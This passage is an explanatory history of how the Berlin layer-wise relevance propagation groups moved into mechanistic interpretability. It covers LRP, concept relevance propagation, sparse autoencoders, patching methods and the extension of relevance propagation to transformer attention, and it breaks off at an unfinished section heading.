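# How Berlin's relevance-propagation researchers moved into mechanistic interpretability after 2023

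## Relevance propagation and mechanistic interpretability before 2023

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining a single output of a neural network. It starts from the output, such as the score an image classifier gives to "cat", and divides this score backwards through the network until every pixel has a share, called its relevance. A heatmap shows each pixel's relevance as a colour. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced the method in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. It became a widely used tool of explainable AI, the field that tries to explain to people why a machine-learning model did what it did.

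Mechanistic interpretability developed largely separately from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Its researchers want to know which internal parts of a network do what, and how the parts combine into something like an algorithm. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) distinguishes methods like LRP, which are used to explain why a model made a particular decision, from mechanistic work, which aims to explain how a model solves a whole class of problems. It also acknowledges that people use the word "mechanistic" inconsistently and that the motivations overlap, so the distinction was never very sharp. Since 2023, the researchers behind LRP have published more and more mechanistic work.

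The Berlin group consists of two teams. Wojciech Samek and Sebastian Lapuschkin head the explainable-AI group at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (HHI), which lists 26 people under them. The other team is the machine learning group at the Technical University of Berlin (TU Berlin), around Klaus-Robert Müller and Oliver Eberle, whose researchers also list BIFOLD, the Berlin Institute for the Foundations of Learning and Data, as an affiliation on papers. The teams share people and papers. For example, Samek listed both HHI and TU Berlin as affiliations on the 2015 LRP paper, which Müller co-authored.

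### How LRP divides a prediction

Each neuron in a network multiplies the activation of each neuron in the layer below by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function to get its own activation. If neuron *i* has activation *a<sub>i</sub>* and the weight between *i* and a higher neuron *k* is *w<sub>ik</sub>*, then the product *a<sub>i</sub>w<sub>ik</sub>* is the contribution of *i* to *k*.

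LRP runs after this forward computation, in the opposite direction. The output neuron gets the prediction score as its relevance. The basic rule then divides the relevance *R<sub>k</sub>* of each neuron among its inputs in proportion to their contributions:

$$R_{i\leftarrow k} = R_k\,\frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

If a neuron has relevance 8 and its two inputs contribute 3 and 1, the larger input receives three quarters of the relevance, which is 6, and the smaller one receives 2. An input that feeds several neurons receives a share from each. These shares add up to its own relevance, which the rule divides again one layer further down.

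Contributions can also be negative. If the two inputs contribute 3 and −1, the sum is 2, and the rule gives them 12 and −4. These still add up to 8, and the minus sign marks an input that counted against the prediction. But the numbers grow without limit as the contributions come closer to cancelling, and at a sum of exactly zero the formula is undefined. Bach and colleagues pointed out that the rule needs an adaptation for that case. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the TU Berlin/BIFOLD team, lists two variants now in common use: an ε-rule for sparser and less noisy explanations, and a γ-rule that emphasises positive contributions over negative ones. Layers that do more than add up weighted inputs, such as the attention layers of language models, need rules of their own.

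The shares of a neuron always add up to what the neuron held, so relevance sums to the same total in every layer. This property is conservation:

$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_{k} R_k^{(l+1)} = \sum_{i} R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_{d} R_d^{(1)}$$

Here *f(x)* is the prediction score, *l* indexes the layers, and the last sum runs over the pixels. Bach and colleagues define LRP by constraints of this kind and note that many different rules satisfy them.

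They also show that conservation alone does not make an explanation good. Their counterexample is a rule for a linear classifier that divides the score among the inputs in proportion to the absolute size of their contributions. With contributions of 3 and −1 and a score of 2, this rule assigns 1.5 and 0.5. These values add up to the score, as conservation requires, but the explanation credits the second input with supporting a prediction that it opposed. A heatmap that satisfies conservation therefore still has to be tested.

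Sensitivity analysis, an older way to make heatmaps, scores a pixel by how strongly the output reacts to small changes in it. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) explains how LRP differs, using a linear model. In that model, sensitivity is the square of the pixel's weight, so a pixel with weight 2 scores 4 in every image. LRP multiplies the weight by the pixel's value, so a pixel with value 0 gets no relevance. Under LRP, a feature is relevant only if it is present and the classifier reacts to it.

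### What a heatmap leaves unused

Suppose the output score is 8, and two hidden neurons, A and B, receive 6 and 2 of it. A passes 4 to the left pixel and 2 to the right one, and B passes 1 to each. The heatmap then shows 5 on the left and 3 on the right. It doesn't show that three quarters of the score went through A, although the method had to compute this to reach the pixels.

In any network, each run of LRP scores all the hidden neurons. *What is relevant in a text document?*, which applies LRP to text, states that every intermediate layer receives relevance values and that each layer's values sum to the prediction score. A heatmap keeps only the values for the input layer, so opposite effects can cancel out completely. For example, a pixel that gets +5 through one neuron and −5 through another appears irrelevant.

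A score on a hidden neuron is of little use, though, to someone who doesn't know what the neuron responds to. Researchers usually found this out through activation maximisation, which means searching a dataset for the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, or generating such inputs from scratch. If the top images for a neuron all show fur, the neuron presumably detects fur. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) explain in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* that heatmaps showed where in an image the important information was, while activation maximisation showed what a model could recognise in general. Neither method showed which of the recognisable things the model had used for a given image.

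### Features and circuits in image models

Mechanistic interpretability researchers studied hidden neurons directly. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, then at OpenAI, examined InceptionV1, an image classifier, neuron by neuron. They proposed that networks consist of features, and that weights connect these features into circuits.

Olah and colleagues use "feature" to mean a direction in the space of a layer's activations, which is a weighted combination of neurons and often just a single neuron. Their most thoroughly studied example is a family of curve detectors in an early layer, neurons that respond to curved boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. The evidence for these detectors went beyond activation maximisation and was considerably more extensive than for most claims about neurons. When Olah and colleagues rotated images that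 excited one detector, its activation fell as that of the next detector in the family rose. They also set weights by hand, following their own account of how curve detection works, and got neurons that behaved much like the learned ones.

A circuit is a small subgraph of the network, made of features and the weights between them, that carries out a particular behaviour. For example, one neuron in a middle layer of InceptionV1 detects cars by combining window detectors at the top of its field of view with wheel detectors at the bottom. A more elaborate circuit has two mirrored pathways, one for dog heads facing left and one for those facing right. The pathways inhibit each other over several layers, then feed neurons that respond to both orientations.

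Circuit analysis of this sort differs from LRP mostly in scope. A relevance score applies to one input, because the formula uses that input's activations. A circuit sits in the weights, which are the same for every input, so claims about it apply to the model in general. Olah and colleagues stress that such claims are falsifiable, since someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. They also concede that claims about tiny subgraphs cover much less than claims about what the whole model does, and in 2020 building up from one to the other was a hope.

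### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

The approach was harder to apply to polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues checked that it was not detecting some subtle quality the three share. They note that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight represents 25 possible connections. Polysemantic neurons are an equal problem for relevance scores, because a high score on the cat-and-car neuron doesn't show whether the model used a cat or a car.

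One explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading them over shared neurons. Olah and colleagues saw what looked like a case of it. The car detector described above is a clean one, but the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Cars and dogs rarely appear together, so later layers can usually still tell them apart.

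Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that superposition occurs in networks small enough to inspect completely. A simplified version of their set-up stores two features in a single number, with feature 1 adding +1 and feature 2 adding −1. To read feature 1, the network sets negative values to zero. To read feature 2, it flips the sign and then does the same. It recovers either feature perfectly when only that one is active, but when both are active they cancel and both are lost. The arrangement is therefore useful only if the features are sparse, meaning rarely active, so that they seldom occur together.

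Their trained networks behaved accordingly. A network with two dimensions to store five features kept only the two most important when all five were frequently active. As the features became sparser, the networks began to store more of them at the cost of some interference, starting with opposite pairs like the one above. Without the step that cuts off negative values, superposition did not appear at any level of sparsity. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over from toy models to real networks.

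### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If features are sparse directions that share neurons, a second network should be able to recover them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. The idea is older than language models, but its use on them grew quickly in 2023, with papers such as *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues.

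Language models of the current type, transformers, turn text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carry a long list of numbers for each token up through the layers. This running list is the residual stream. In every layer an attention part moves information between tokens, and an MLP, a plain block of neurons, processes each token separately; both add their results to the stream. The autoencoder of Cunningham and colleagues takes an activation vector *x* from the model and computes

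$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = M^{\top}c$$

where ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each row of the matrix *M* is one dictionary entry, or sparse feature, and *c* says how active each entry is. Training minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\lVert c\rVert_1$$

The first term penalizes errors in reconstructing *x*. The second penalizes every active entry, with strength α, so the autoencoder learns to use few of them. In one setting, the dictionary had 1,024 entries, twice the 512 numbers in the activation vector of Pythia-70M, a small language model.

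One entry responded almost only to apostrophes. When Cunningham and colleagues removed it from the residual stream, the model's score for "s" as the next token fell more than its score for any other token, which makes sense for a model that completes "let's". Other entries responded to apostrophes in words such as "won't" and "we'll".

The results over the whole dictionary were more mixed. Cunningham and colleagues had a language model describe each entry and then predict, from the description alone, where the entry would be active. The interpretability score is the correlation between predicted and real activity. Dictionary entries scored far better than single neurons in the early layers, but the advantage shrank in later layers and was minimal in the last. The first five entries of one dictionary, listed without selection, scored between −0.11 and 0.57. These results are good evidence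 that dictionary entries are more interpretable than neurons on average, but they do not show that every entry has a clear meaning.

A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing activations at one point. If an MLP turns "apostrophe after *let*" into "expect *s*", an autoencoder on the output can find the second feature, while a transcoder can also show which input features lead to it. This makes transcoders useful for tracing circuits.

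### Activation patching and attribution patching

Finding a feature in a model does not show that the model uses it. To test whether it does, mechanistic researchers mostly rely on activation patching (also called causal tracing or interchange intervention), which replaces a component's activation with its value on another input and measures the change in the output. Zhang and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, trace the method to work from 2020.

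The standard example is indirect object identification. A model reads "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to" and should continue with "Bob". A researcher runs the model on a second sentence in which Vanessa replaces Bob, stores the activations, and copies those of one component, which can be a neuron, a whole layer or a sparse feature, into the run on the first sentence. If the prediction moves towards "Vanessa", that component carries information about who the recipient is. Cunningham and colleagues needed fewer patches to reach a given change in the output with sparse features than with principal components, an older way of splitting activations into directions.

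Patching intervenes directly on the model, so its result for one component and one pair of inputs is hard to dispute. It is slow, however, because each patch requires a separate run of the model. The compute needed grows in proportion to the number of components, which Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, describe as potentially prohibitive for the largest language models.

Attribution patching avoids most of the runs by estimating the effect from a gradient. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced it after a project that he had begun at the AI company Anthropic. The estimate for a component *n* is

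$$\hat{c}(n) = \bigl(n_{\text{patch}} - n_{\text{original}}\bigr)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n}\bigg|_{n_{\text{original}}}$$

where 𝓛 is the measured output. In words: take the change that the patch would make to the activation, and multiply it by how strongly the output currently reacts to that activation. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimate for all components together. If patching would change an activation from 2 to 5 and the output rises by 0.1 per unit, the estimated effect is 0.3.

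The estimate is accurate only to the extent that the output keeps changing at the same rate as the activation changes. If the output equals an activation up to 1 and then stays flat, patching the activation from 3 to 0 lowers the output by 1. But the gradient at 3 is zero, so attribution patching gives an estimate of zero. Kramár and colleagues identified two classes of failure in their tests of the method.

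By this point the two traditions were describing similar methods in different terms. LRP and attribution patching both score every hidden component in a single backward pass. They differ in what they multiply the activation by and in whether they compare against a second input.

### Two meanings of faithfulness

Both fields call a good explanation faithful, but they test for different things. In explainable AI, faithfulness usually means input faithfulness, or how well a heatmap predicts the change in output when parts of the input are removed. *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (Arras et al., 2016) reports an early test of this kind, which deleted words to compare LRP with sensitivity analysis on a network that sorts texts by topic. For example, if deleting the two words the heatmap ranks as most relevant lowers the score for "sport" from 8 to 2, while deleting two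 random words lowers it only to 7, the heatmap has found words that matter.

Circuit faithfulness is the share of a model's behaviour that remains when everything outside the circuit is switched off (ablated). If the full model scores "Bob" above "Alice" by a margin of 4, and the circuit alone does so by a margin of 3, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.75. This test removes the supposedly unimportant parts to check that the behaviour survives, whereas the heatmap test removes the supposedly important parts to check that the output gets worse. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also use "faithfulness" for how closely a fast estimate agrees with activation patching.

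Both kinds of score depend on the method of removal. An experimenter can replace an activation with zero, an average or its value on another input, and Zhang and Nanda found little consensus in the literature on such choices. Redundancy is also a problem for both tests. If two words are each enough for the model to predict "sport", deleting one leaves the prediction unchanged, even though a heatmap that credits both is right. Similarly, if two components do the same job, a circuit that contains only one can get a perfect score while omitting the other.

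## 2022 to 2023: concept relevance propagation asks what a neuron stands for

Concept relevance propagation (CRP) uses the relevance scores that LRP computes for hidden neurons when it makes a heatmap. For a single prediction, CRP picks out the hidden units that contributed most, draws a separate heatmap for each, and adds example images that suggest what the unit detects. Achtibat and colleagues at Fraunhofer HHI released the preprint *From "Where" to "What"* in June 2022, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the article in September 2023.

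### Following one channel back to the pixels

Most of the networks in these experiments are convolutional image classifiers. Such a network slides many small pattern detectors, called filters, over the image, and the outputs of one filter at all positions form a channel. In VGG-16, the classifier that Achtibat and colleagues use most, the later layers have 512 channels each. Since a single filter produces the whole channel, they treat the channel as a detector for one concept, such as fur. The method then has four steps:

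1. Run the network on an image, then run LRP backwards from the score of one class, say "dog", to a chosen hidden layer.
2. Add up the relevance within each channel of that layer and rank the channels by their totals.
3. Take a high-ranking channel, set the relevance of all other channels in the layer to zero, and continue the backward pass to the pixels. This gives a heatmap for that channel alone.
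4. Search a dataset for the images in which the same channel was most relevant, and show them next to the heatmap.

The third step changes the LRP rule by one factor:

$$R_{i\leftarrow k}(x\mid\theta\cup\theta_l)=\frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}\cdot\Bigl(\sum_{c\in\theta_l}\delta_{kc}\Bigr)\cdot R_k(x\mid\theta)$$

Here *x* is the image, θ is the set of conditions that already apply in higher layers (such as the class "dog"), and θ<sub>l</sub> is the set of channels to keep in layer *l*. The symbol δ<sub>kc</sub> is 1 if neuron *k* belongs to channel *c* and 0 otherwise. The bracket is 1 for neurons in the chosen channels and 0 for all others, and the rest of the formula is ordinary LRP.

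A mask of ones and zeros is enough because relevance is additive. The fractions in the formula come from the forward pass, so the mask doesn't change them. The relevance that reaches a pixel is the sum of the amounts that came through each channel, and setting a channel's relevance to zero removes exactly its amount. LRP had always masked the output in the same way. To explain "dog", one starts from the dog score and sets the scores of all other classes to zero. CRP extends this masking to hidden layers.

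Suppose the score for "dog" is 1.0, and a hidden layer has two channels, one for fur with relevance 0.6 and one for eyes with relevance 0.4. The image has six patches, and the dog's eye is in the first. The fur channel passes 0.1 of relevance to each patch, and the eye channel passes all 0.4 to the first.

| | Patch 1 (eye) | Patches 2 to 6, each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap for the fur channel | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
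| Heatmap for the eye channel | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Ordinary LRP heatmap | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The two conditional heatmaps add up to the ordinary one. Fur contributes more in total than the eye, but its contribution is spread over a larger area. In the ordinary heatmap, the eye patch is five times as bright as any other, so a viewer would wrongly conclude that the model recognised the dog mainly by its eye. Achtibat and colleagues found the same pattern for "fur" and "eye" in a real dog image.

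The conditional heatmap shows where a channel's share of the score came from. It doesn't show what the network would do without the channel, because the mask only blocks relevance during the backward pass and doesn't change the prediction. Testing that requires changing the forward pass.

Conditions can also span several layers. If θ includes two channels in the same layer, their heatmaps add up, but if it includes one channel in each of two layers, only relevance that passed through both is kept. Repeating this layer by layer gives what Achtibat and colleagues call a concept composition graph, which shows which lower channels a higher channel drew on. In one example, a VGG-16 channel they labelled "animal on branch" helped to classify a photo of a bee-eater, a brightly coloured bird. That channel's relevance flowed to lower channels with labels such as "wood (horizontal)" and "colorful feathers".

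The graph resembles the circuits that Olah and colleagues found in InceptionV1, but it applies to a single image. It is also a hypothesis about the network, which one could test by switching off "wood (horizontal)" and checking whether "animal on branch" responds less.

### Choosing example images by relevance

To find the example images, Achtibat and colleagues replace activation maximisation with relevance maximisation (RelMax), which ranks the images in a dataset by the channel's relevance for the prediction. They score an image either by the sum of relevance over the channel or by its largest value:

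$$\mathcal{T}_{\text{sum}}(x)=\sum_i R_i(x\mid\theta),\qquad \mathcal{T}_{\max}(x)=\max_i R_i(x\mid\theta)$$

The two rankings differ because a strong activation can have no effect on later layers. For example, a neuron might subtract its second input from its first and set negative results to zero. If the inputs are 9 and 10, the result is zero and neither input gets any relevance. If they are 4 and 1, the result is 3 and both inputs matter. Activation maximisation would pick the first case to illustrate the first input, although the network did not use it there. In one channel of a ResNet, another common image classifier, the correlation between the neurons' average activation and their average relevance was only 0.111.

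In a late layer of VGG-16, the images that activate channel 361 most contain thin white lines, such as spider webs and whiskers, but the images in which it is most relevant mostly contain written characters. In the first layer of a bird classifier, two channels both respond most strongly to green, but the model uses one of them to detect yellow. Because of the channels' weights, red suppresses the activation of one and blue suppresses the activation of the other. Yellow light consists of red and green, so only the channel that blue suppresses still responds to it.

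Relevance-based examples were also more stable. Across the layers of VGG-16, switching between sum and maximum changed the example sets less for relevance than for activation. For channel 126 of one layer, for example, summed relevance, maximum relevance and maximum activation all gave pictures of bow ties and neckties, while summed activation gave round orange objects. This stability favours relevance, but a stable method can still be wrong, and Achtibat and colleagues concede that it is hard to measure which examples explain a concept better.

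Relevance depends on how the model used a channel on one particular dataset. If the model later sees different images, what the channel can respond to may matter more than what it was useful for before. Achtibat and colleagues recommend looking at both sets of examples. The computing time is modest. Ranking 50,000 images for all the convolutional layers of a VGG-16 network took 21 minutes on one graphics card, and explaining a new image afterwards took less than a second.

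### Watermarks, band-aids and swimming trunks

Much of the Fraunhofer HHI team's earlier work looked for "Clever Hans" behaviour, where a model gets the right answer from a cue unrelated to the task. The name comes from a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. Heatmaps can reveal such cues in single images, and CRP can also trace a cue through the dataset.

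Achtibat and colleagues started from a photo of a safe, where the heatmap highlighted a faint watermark across the middle. Several channels, including 361, were responsible for that region. When the researchers set the 20 most relevant channels there to zero, the model became less confident but still recognised the safe. They then looked for the classes in which channel 361 was most relevant. Photos of whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers carried similar watermarks, some hard to see with the naked eye. The channel also helped the model to recognise pumas by their whiskers, so deleting it altogether would have damaged legitimate predictions. Achtibat and colleagues suggest corrections for specific classes instead.

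A second experiment used photos of skin lesions, some of which show colourful band-aids. A VGG-16 network had learned to use the band-aids in its diagnoses, and CRP traced this to channel 248 in a late layer, among others. To test the effect, Achtibat and colleagues copied the activations in the band-aid region of one image into 160 randomly chosen images without band-aids. The score for a class of harmless moles rose more than the score for any other class. When they replaced the band-aid region in 25 images with average activations from plain skin, that score fell, and in some images the predicted diagnosis changed.

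This is activation patching, although Achtibat and colleagues describe it as inserting and replacing concepts. It is stronger evidence than a heatmap because it shows that the hidden representation of a band-aid changes the diagnosis. But they copied all channels in the region at once, so the experiment doesn't show that channel 248 carries the effect, only that the channel's relevance grew along with the effect.

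In a simpler example, a photo of a man standing in water, the most relevant channels for the class "swimming trunks" seemed to detect skin, hair and water. None of the top five seemed to detect the trunks. The model's confidence fell quickly when the skin channels were set to zero.

Achtibat and colleagues also asked how many channels a person would have to look at to understand a prediction. They took 250 random images that VGG-16 classified with a probability above 50%, ranked the 512 channels of a late layer by relevance for each image, and switched them off one by one. Switching off the 14 most relevant channels cut the model's output by 85% on average, and switching off 20 cut it by 95%. Relevance was more spread out, with 100 channels accounting for 95% of the positive relevance. About 300 channels did not contribute to a typical prediction.

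They conclude that a small fraction of the channels is enough to understand a prediction. The first result is weak support for this, because a prediction can depend on a few channels and still need the others. Their test in the opposite order is more informative. When they switched off the least relevant channels first, the output fell below 15% of its original value only once about four channels were left. This is close to a test of circuit faithfulness, but it somewhat overstates how well the method works. The channels removed first include those that lower the prediction's score, so removing them tends to raise it.

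According to Fraunhofer HHI's *concept relevance propagation* page, the team went on to apply CRP to object detectors, where it revealed channels that focused on the background instead of the object. The team also used CRP in a cycle of finding and correcting spurious behaviour.

### A test with 125 people

The article also includes a user study of whether people without technical training could use the explanations to find a spurious cue. Achtibat and colleagues trained two VGG-16 models, one on images where a black border appeared only in certain classes, which made it a useful clue, and one on images that all had the border, which made it useless. Cropping out the border lowered the first model's score for the class by 31.2% on average and the second model's by 0.3%, so the researchers knew the correct answers in advance.

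In September 2022, 125 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, took part in the study, with 25 for each of five explanation methods. The methods were CRP, LRP and three widely used heatmap methods from other groups, Grad-CAM, SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Each participant saw 14 images with explanations, seven for each model, and judged whether the border had influenced each prediction. Guessing would give the correct answer 50% of the time.

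| Method | Correct answers | Reported confidence | Reported clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRP with example images | 80.9% | 76.1% | 64.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 63.7% | 70.5% | 64.9% |
| SHAP | 58.3% | 74.2% | 67.7% |
| LRP | 56.6% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 51.7% | 77.0% | 70.7% |

CRP performed best by a wide margin. With the team's own LRP heatmaps, people did only slightly better than chance, yet they found these heatmaps the clearest of all. The group with the least useful explanations was also the most confident. How convincing people find an explanation is evidently a poor guide to whether it helps them.

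The margin may overstate what CRP itself contributes. The CRP group saw four channels per image, each with a heatmap, example images and a short text label. The automatic captioning tool MILAN suggested the labels, and Achtibat and colleagues refined them where they thought necessary. The other groups got a heatmap without labels. A label that mentioned a border or a frame would largely answer the question, so the study shows that the combination of heatmaps, examples and labels works, but not how much the conditional heatmaps added.

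Participants also knew which artifact to look for, which is easier than finding an unknown flaw. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Even with this help, the CRP group wrongly blamed the border in 27% of the cases where it had no influence.

CRP also had the lowest clarity rating, perhaps because it gives people more to look at. Inspecting every prediction this way is impractical for a model in daily use. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, reduce the work by comparing each prediction with typical ones. Their method, prototypical concept-based explanation, describes a prediction by the list of its channels' relevance scores and groups these lists within each class. The centre of a group is a prototype, a typical way in which the model recognises that class. The model might recognise some ambulances by their stripes and others by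 their lettering. A prediction that lies far from every prototype is unusual, and the differences in relevance show which channels make it so. The method can therefore flag odd images and odd reasoning without someone checking every heatmap, but it can't flag faulty reasoning that is common. If most training photos of a class carry a watermark, relying on it is typical, and someone still has to look at the prototype to notice.

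### Does one channel stand for one concept?

CRP computes the relevance of a channel correctly, in LRP's sense, whatever the channel detects. Treating this as the relevance of a concept requires assuming that each channel stands for exactly one concept. Achtibat and colleagues make this assumption "for simplicity" and acknowledge that it will not hold in general.

Their own counterexample is channel 350 in one VGG-16 layer, which responds both to cars and to coarse patterns. Of the ten classes that activate it most, eight are types of vehicle and the other two are bananas and artichokes. Ranking by relevance (RelMax) instead puts alligators, limousines and crocodiles at the top. The channel accounted for 5.1% of the layer's relevance in the top alligator image, but only 0.8% in the ambulance image that activated it most. RelMax therefore shows more accurately what the model uses the channel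 for, but the channel still responds to more than one concept.

For a new image, the channel's heatmap can help tell its meanings apart by showing which part of the picture the relevance came from. Choosing example images separately for each class also helps, since it can separate the alligators from the limousines. With either method, a person still has to work out which meaning applies, and in some cases Achtibat and colleagues couldn't. For a photo of a koala, four of the five most relevant channels pointed to the animal's face, but the researchers could not say what these channels detected there.

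In 2022 and 2023, the Berlin researchers knew the circuits literature well and built on it, but they used it as evidence that neurons have meanings and left aside its claims about how weights connect neurons into algorithms. They cite *Thread: Circuits* (2020), the collection of articles that includes *Zoom In*, several times, mainly to support the claim that concepts people can understand emerge in single neurons, and they recommend its "illustrative discussion" of this point to readers. They also credit a 2018 article by Olah and colleagues with an informal proof of concept for locating concepts through attribution, and they introduce RelMax by quoting Olah's earlier remark that "we have almost no clue how to select meaningful directions".

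They were more optimistic about polysemantic neurons than the circuits researchers were. A footnote cites earlier literature for the claim that "the occurrence of polysemantic units is rare for models trained on ImageNet", the standard collection of labelled photos. This is hard to reconcile with *Zoom In*, which treats polysemantic neurons in an ImageNet model as a serious obstacle.

The opposite problem is that one concept can be spread over several channels. Achtibat and colleagues tried grouping channels that respond to the same things, but found that this can combine channels the model uses differently. Four channels in a VGG-16 layer all responded to buttons and keys and had similar activations. For an image of a remote control, the two channels for round buttons had positive relevance, while the channel for keyboard layouts had negative relevance. For a laptop, the signs were almost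 exactly reversed. The fourth channel mattered little for either device but was important for typewriters. Merging the four into one "button" concept would have hidden how the model tells these devices apart.

### Directions instead of channels

Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), from Müller's team at TU Berlin, dropped the assumption that concepts line up with channels. In *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, a preprint published six months after the one on CRP, they look for directions in a layer's activation space. Their method, disentangled relevant subspace analysis, uses sets of these directions to divide the layer into subspaces that each capture a different part of what the model relies on.

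Technically, the method inserts a rotation into the network and then immediately undoes it. The prediction stays the same, but relevance now passes through the rotated directions on its way back and can be counted there. Write *a* for the layer's activations and *c* for each channel's relevance per unit of activation, so that the total relevance is *a*<sup>⊤</sup>*c*. If the columns of *U<sub>k</sub>* are the directions of subspace *k*, its relevance is

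$$R_k = (U_k^{\top}a)^{\top}(U_k^{\top}c),\qquad \sum_k R_k = a^{\top}c$$

Relevance is conserved, meaning the parts add up to the total, because the directions are all at right angles to each other and together span the whole space. Each subspace can have its own heatmap, as a channel does in CRP.

Suppose that fur always excites two channels equally, and that in one image both have activation 4, with relevance 0.6 and 0.4. CRP would report two concepts of roughly similar importance. Rotating the axes can give one direction that measures what the channels have in common and another that measures their difference. The difference is zero, so it gets no relevance, and the common direction gets all of the 1.0. The explanation then correctly contains one concept. Adding the two channels' scores would also give 1.0 here, but it would count images in which only one of the channels is active for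 an unrelated reason.

Chormai and colleagues find the rotation by optimisation. They search for subspaces that capture a lot of relevance, and favour solutions in which a subspace matters greatly for some images and little for others. Principal component analysis instead finds the directions along which activations vary most, though much of that variation may not affect the network's output. If the photos in a dataset differ mainly in brightness and the classifier's output doesn't depend on brightness, principal component analysis would still put brightness first, whereas an analysis based on relevance would leave it out.

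This handles concepts spread over several channels, and some polysemantic channels, but it can't undo superposition in general. A layer with 512 channels has at most 512 directions at right angles to each other, and under superposition it represents more features than that. When two features share a single number, as in the toy example above, rotation can't separate them.

Sparse autoencoders drop this restriction, because their dictionary entries need not be at right angles to each other. But Cunningham and colleagues trained theirs without regard to how the model later uses the activations, so an entry can be active on many inputs and still barely affect the output.

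## 2024: AttnLRP carries relevance through language models

The image classifiers in the CRP experiments consist mostly of weighted sums, which suit LRP's basic rule. Transformers also multiply activations by other activations and rescale whole layers at once, and the basic rule fails for these operations. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) worked out rules for them in *AttnLRP*. With these rules, one backward pass gives a relevance score to every hidden neuron of a language model, which methods like CRP need as a starting point. The work came from the Fraunhofer HHI team, and its first author, Reduan Achtibat, had also led the CRP paper.

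### Where the basic rule breaks down

An attention layer computes three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. Each is a weighted sum of the token's activations. The layer compares a token's query with the keys of other tokens to get scores, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The output for the token is the average of the values under these weights:

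$$A=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right),\qquad O=AV,\qquad \mathrm{softmax}_j(x)=\frac{e^{x_j}}{\sum_k e^{x_k}}$$

*Q*, *K* and *V* hold the queries, keys and values of all tokens, *A* holds the attention weights, and *d<sub>k</sub>* is the length of a key. In the earlier sentence about Alice and Bob, the last token, "to", might put a weight of 0.9 on "Bob" and so copy mostly the value of "Bob".

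LRP's basic rule divides relevance among the contributions to a sum, so it doesn't apply to the softmax, where an attention weight is not a sum of contributions. If two scores are both 0, each weight is still 0.5. Early LRP variants kept the total relevance constant anyway. Some passed each weight's relevance directly to its score, and others shared the unexplained part equally among all scores. Both methods can assign relevance to a score of 0. At the next step down, the basic rule divides this relevance by the score, and only a tiny constant, ε, prevents division by zero. If ε is 0.000001, a relevance of 4 becomes 4,000,000. When Achtibat and colleagues tried both variants on LLaMa 2-7b, a language model with seven billion parameters, relevance values reached a magnitude of 10<sup>15</sup> and the heatmaps looked like random noise.

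The step *O* = *AV* causes a different problem because both factors are activations. In an ordinary layer, one factor is a fixed weight, so the basic rule assigns the relevance to the other factor, the activation. Applying that rule to both *A* and *V* counts the same relevance twice.

Normalisation layers divide every activation by a measure of the activations' overall size, so doubling all the activations leaves the output unchanged. A method that assigns relevance to inputs according to how strongly the output responds to them therefore assigns them almost none. With typical settings, more than 99% of the relevance would go to a constant instead of the inputs.

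### Treating attention weights as constants

Researchers had been adapting LRP to transformers for years, often for limited purposes. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), for example, used it to score attention heads, the separate attention computations that run in parallel within a layer. The paper traced relevance back only to the layer being studied, not to the input words.

In 2022 Ameen Ali, with Eberle and Müller of the TU Berlin team and others, proposed a simple and stable solution in *XAI for Transformers*, which treats the attention weights and the divisors in the normalisation layers as constants during the backward pass. The product *AV* then becomes an ordinary layer with fixed weights *A*, and the basic rule passes all the relevance to the values. Normalisation becomes a fixed rescaling, so relevance passes through it unchanged. Both steps conserve total relevance.

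The drawback of treating attention weights as constants is that no relevance reaches the queries and keys. Suppose the model completes a sentence with "Bob" because "Alice" occurs twice, which shifts attention to the other name. The value vector at "Bob" carries the answer, while the repeated "Alice" matters only because it changes the attention weights. The heatmap therefore highlights "Bob" but leaves out the repetition that led the model to choose that name.

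### Splitting the relevance of a product

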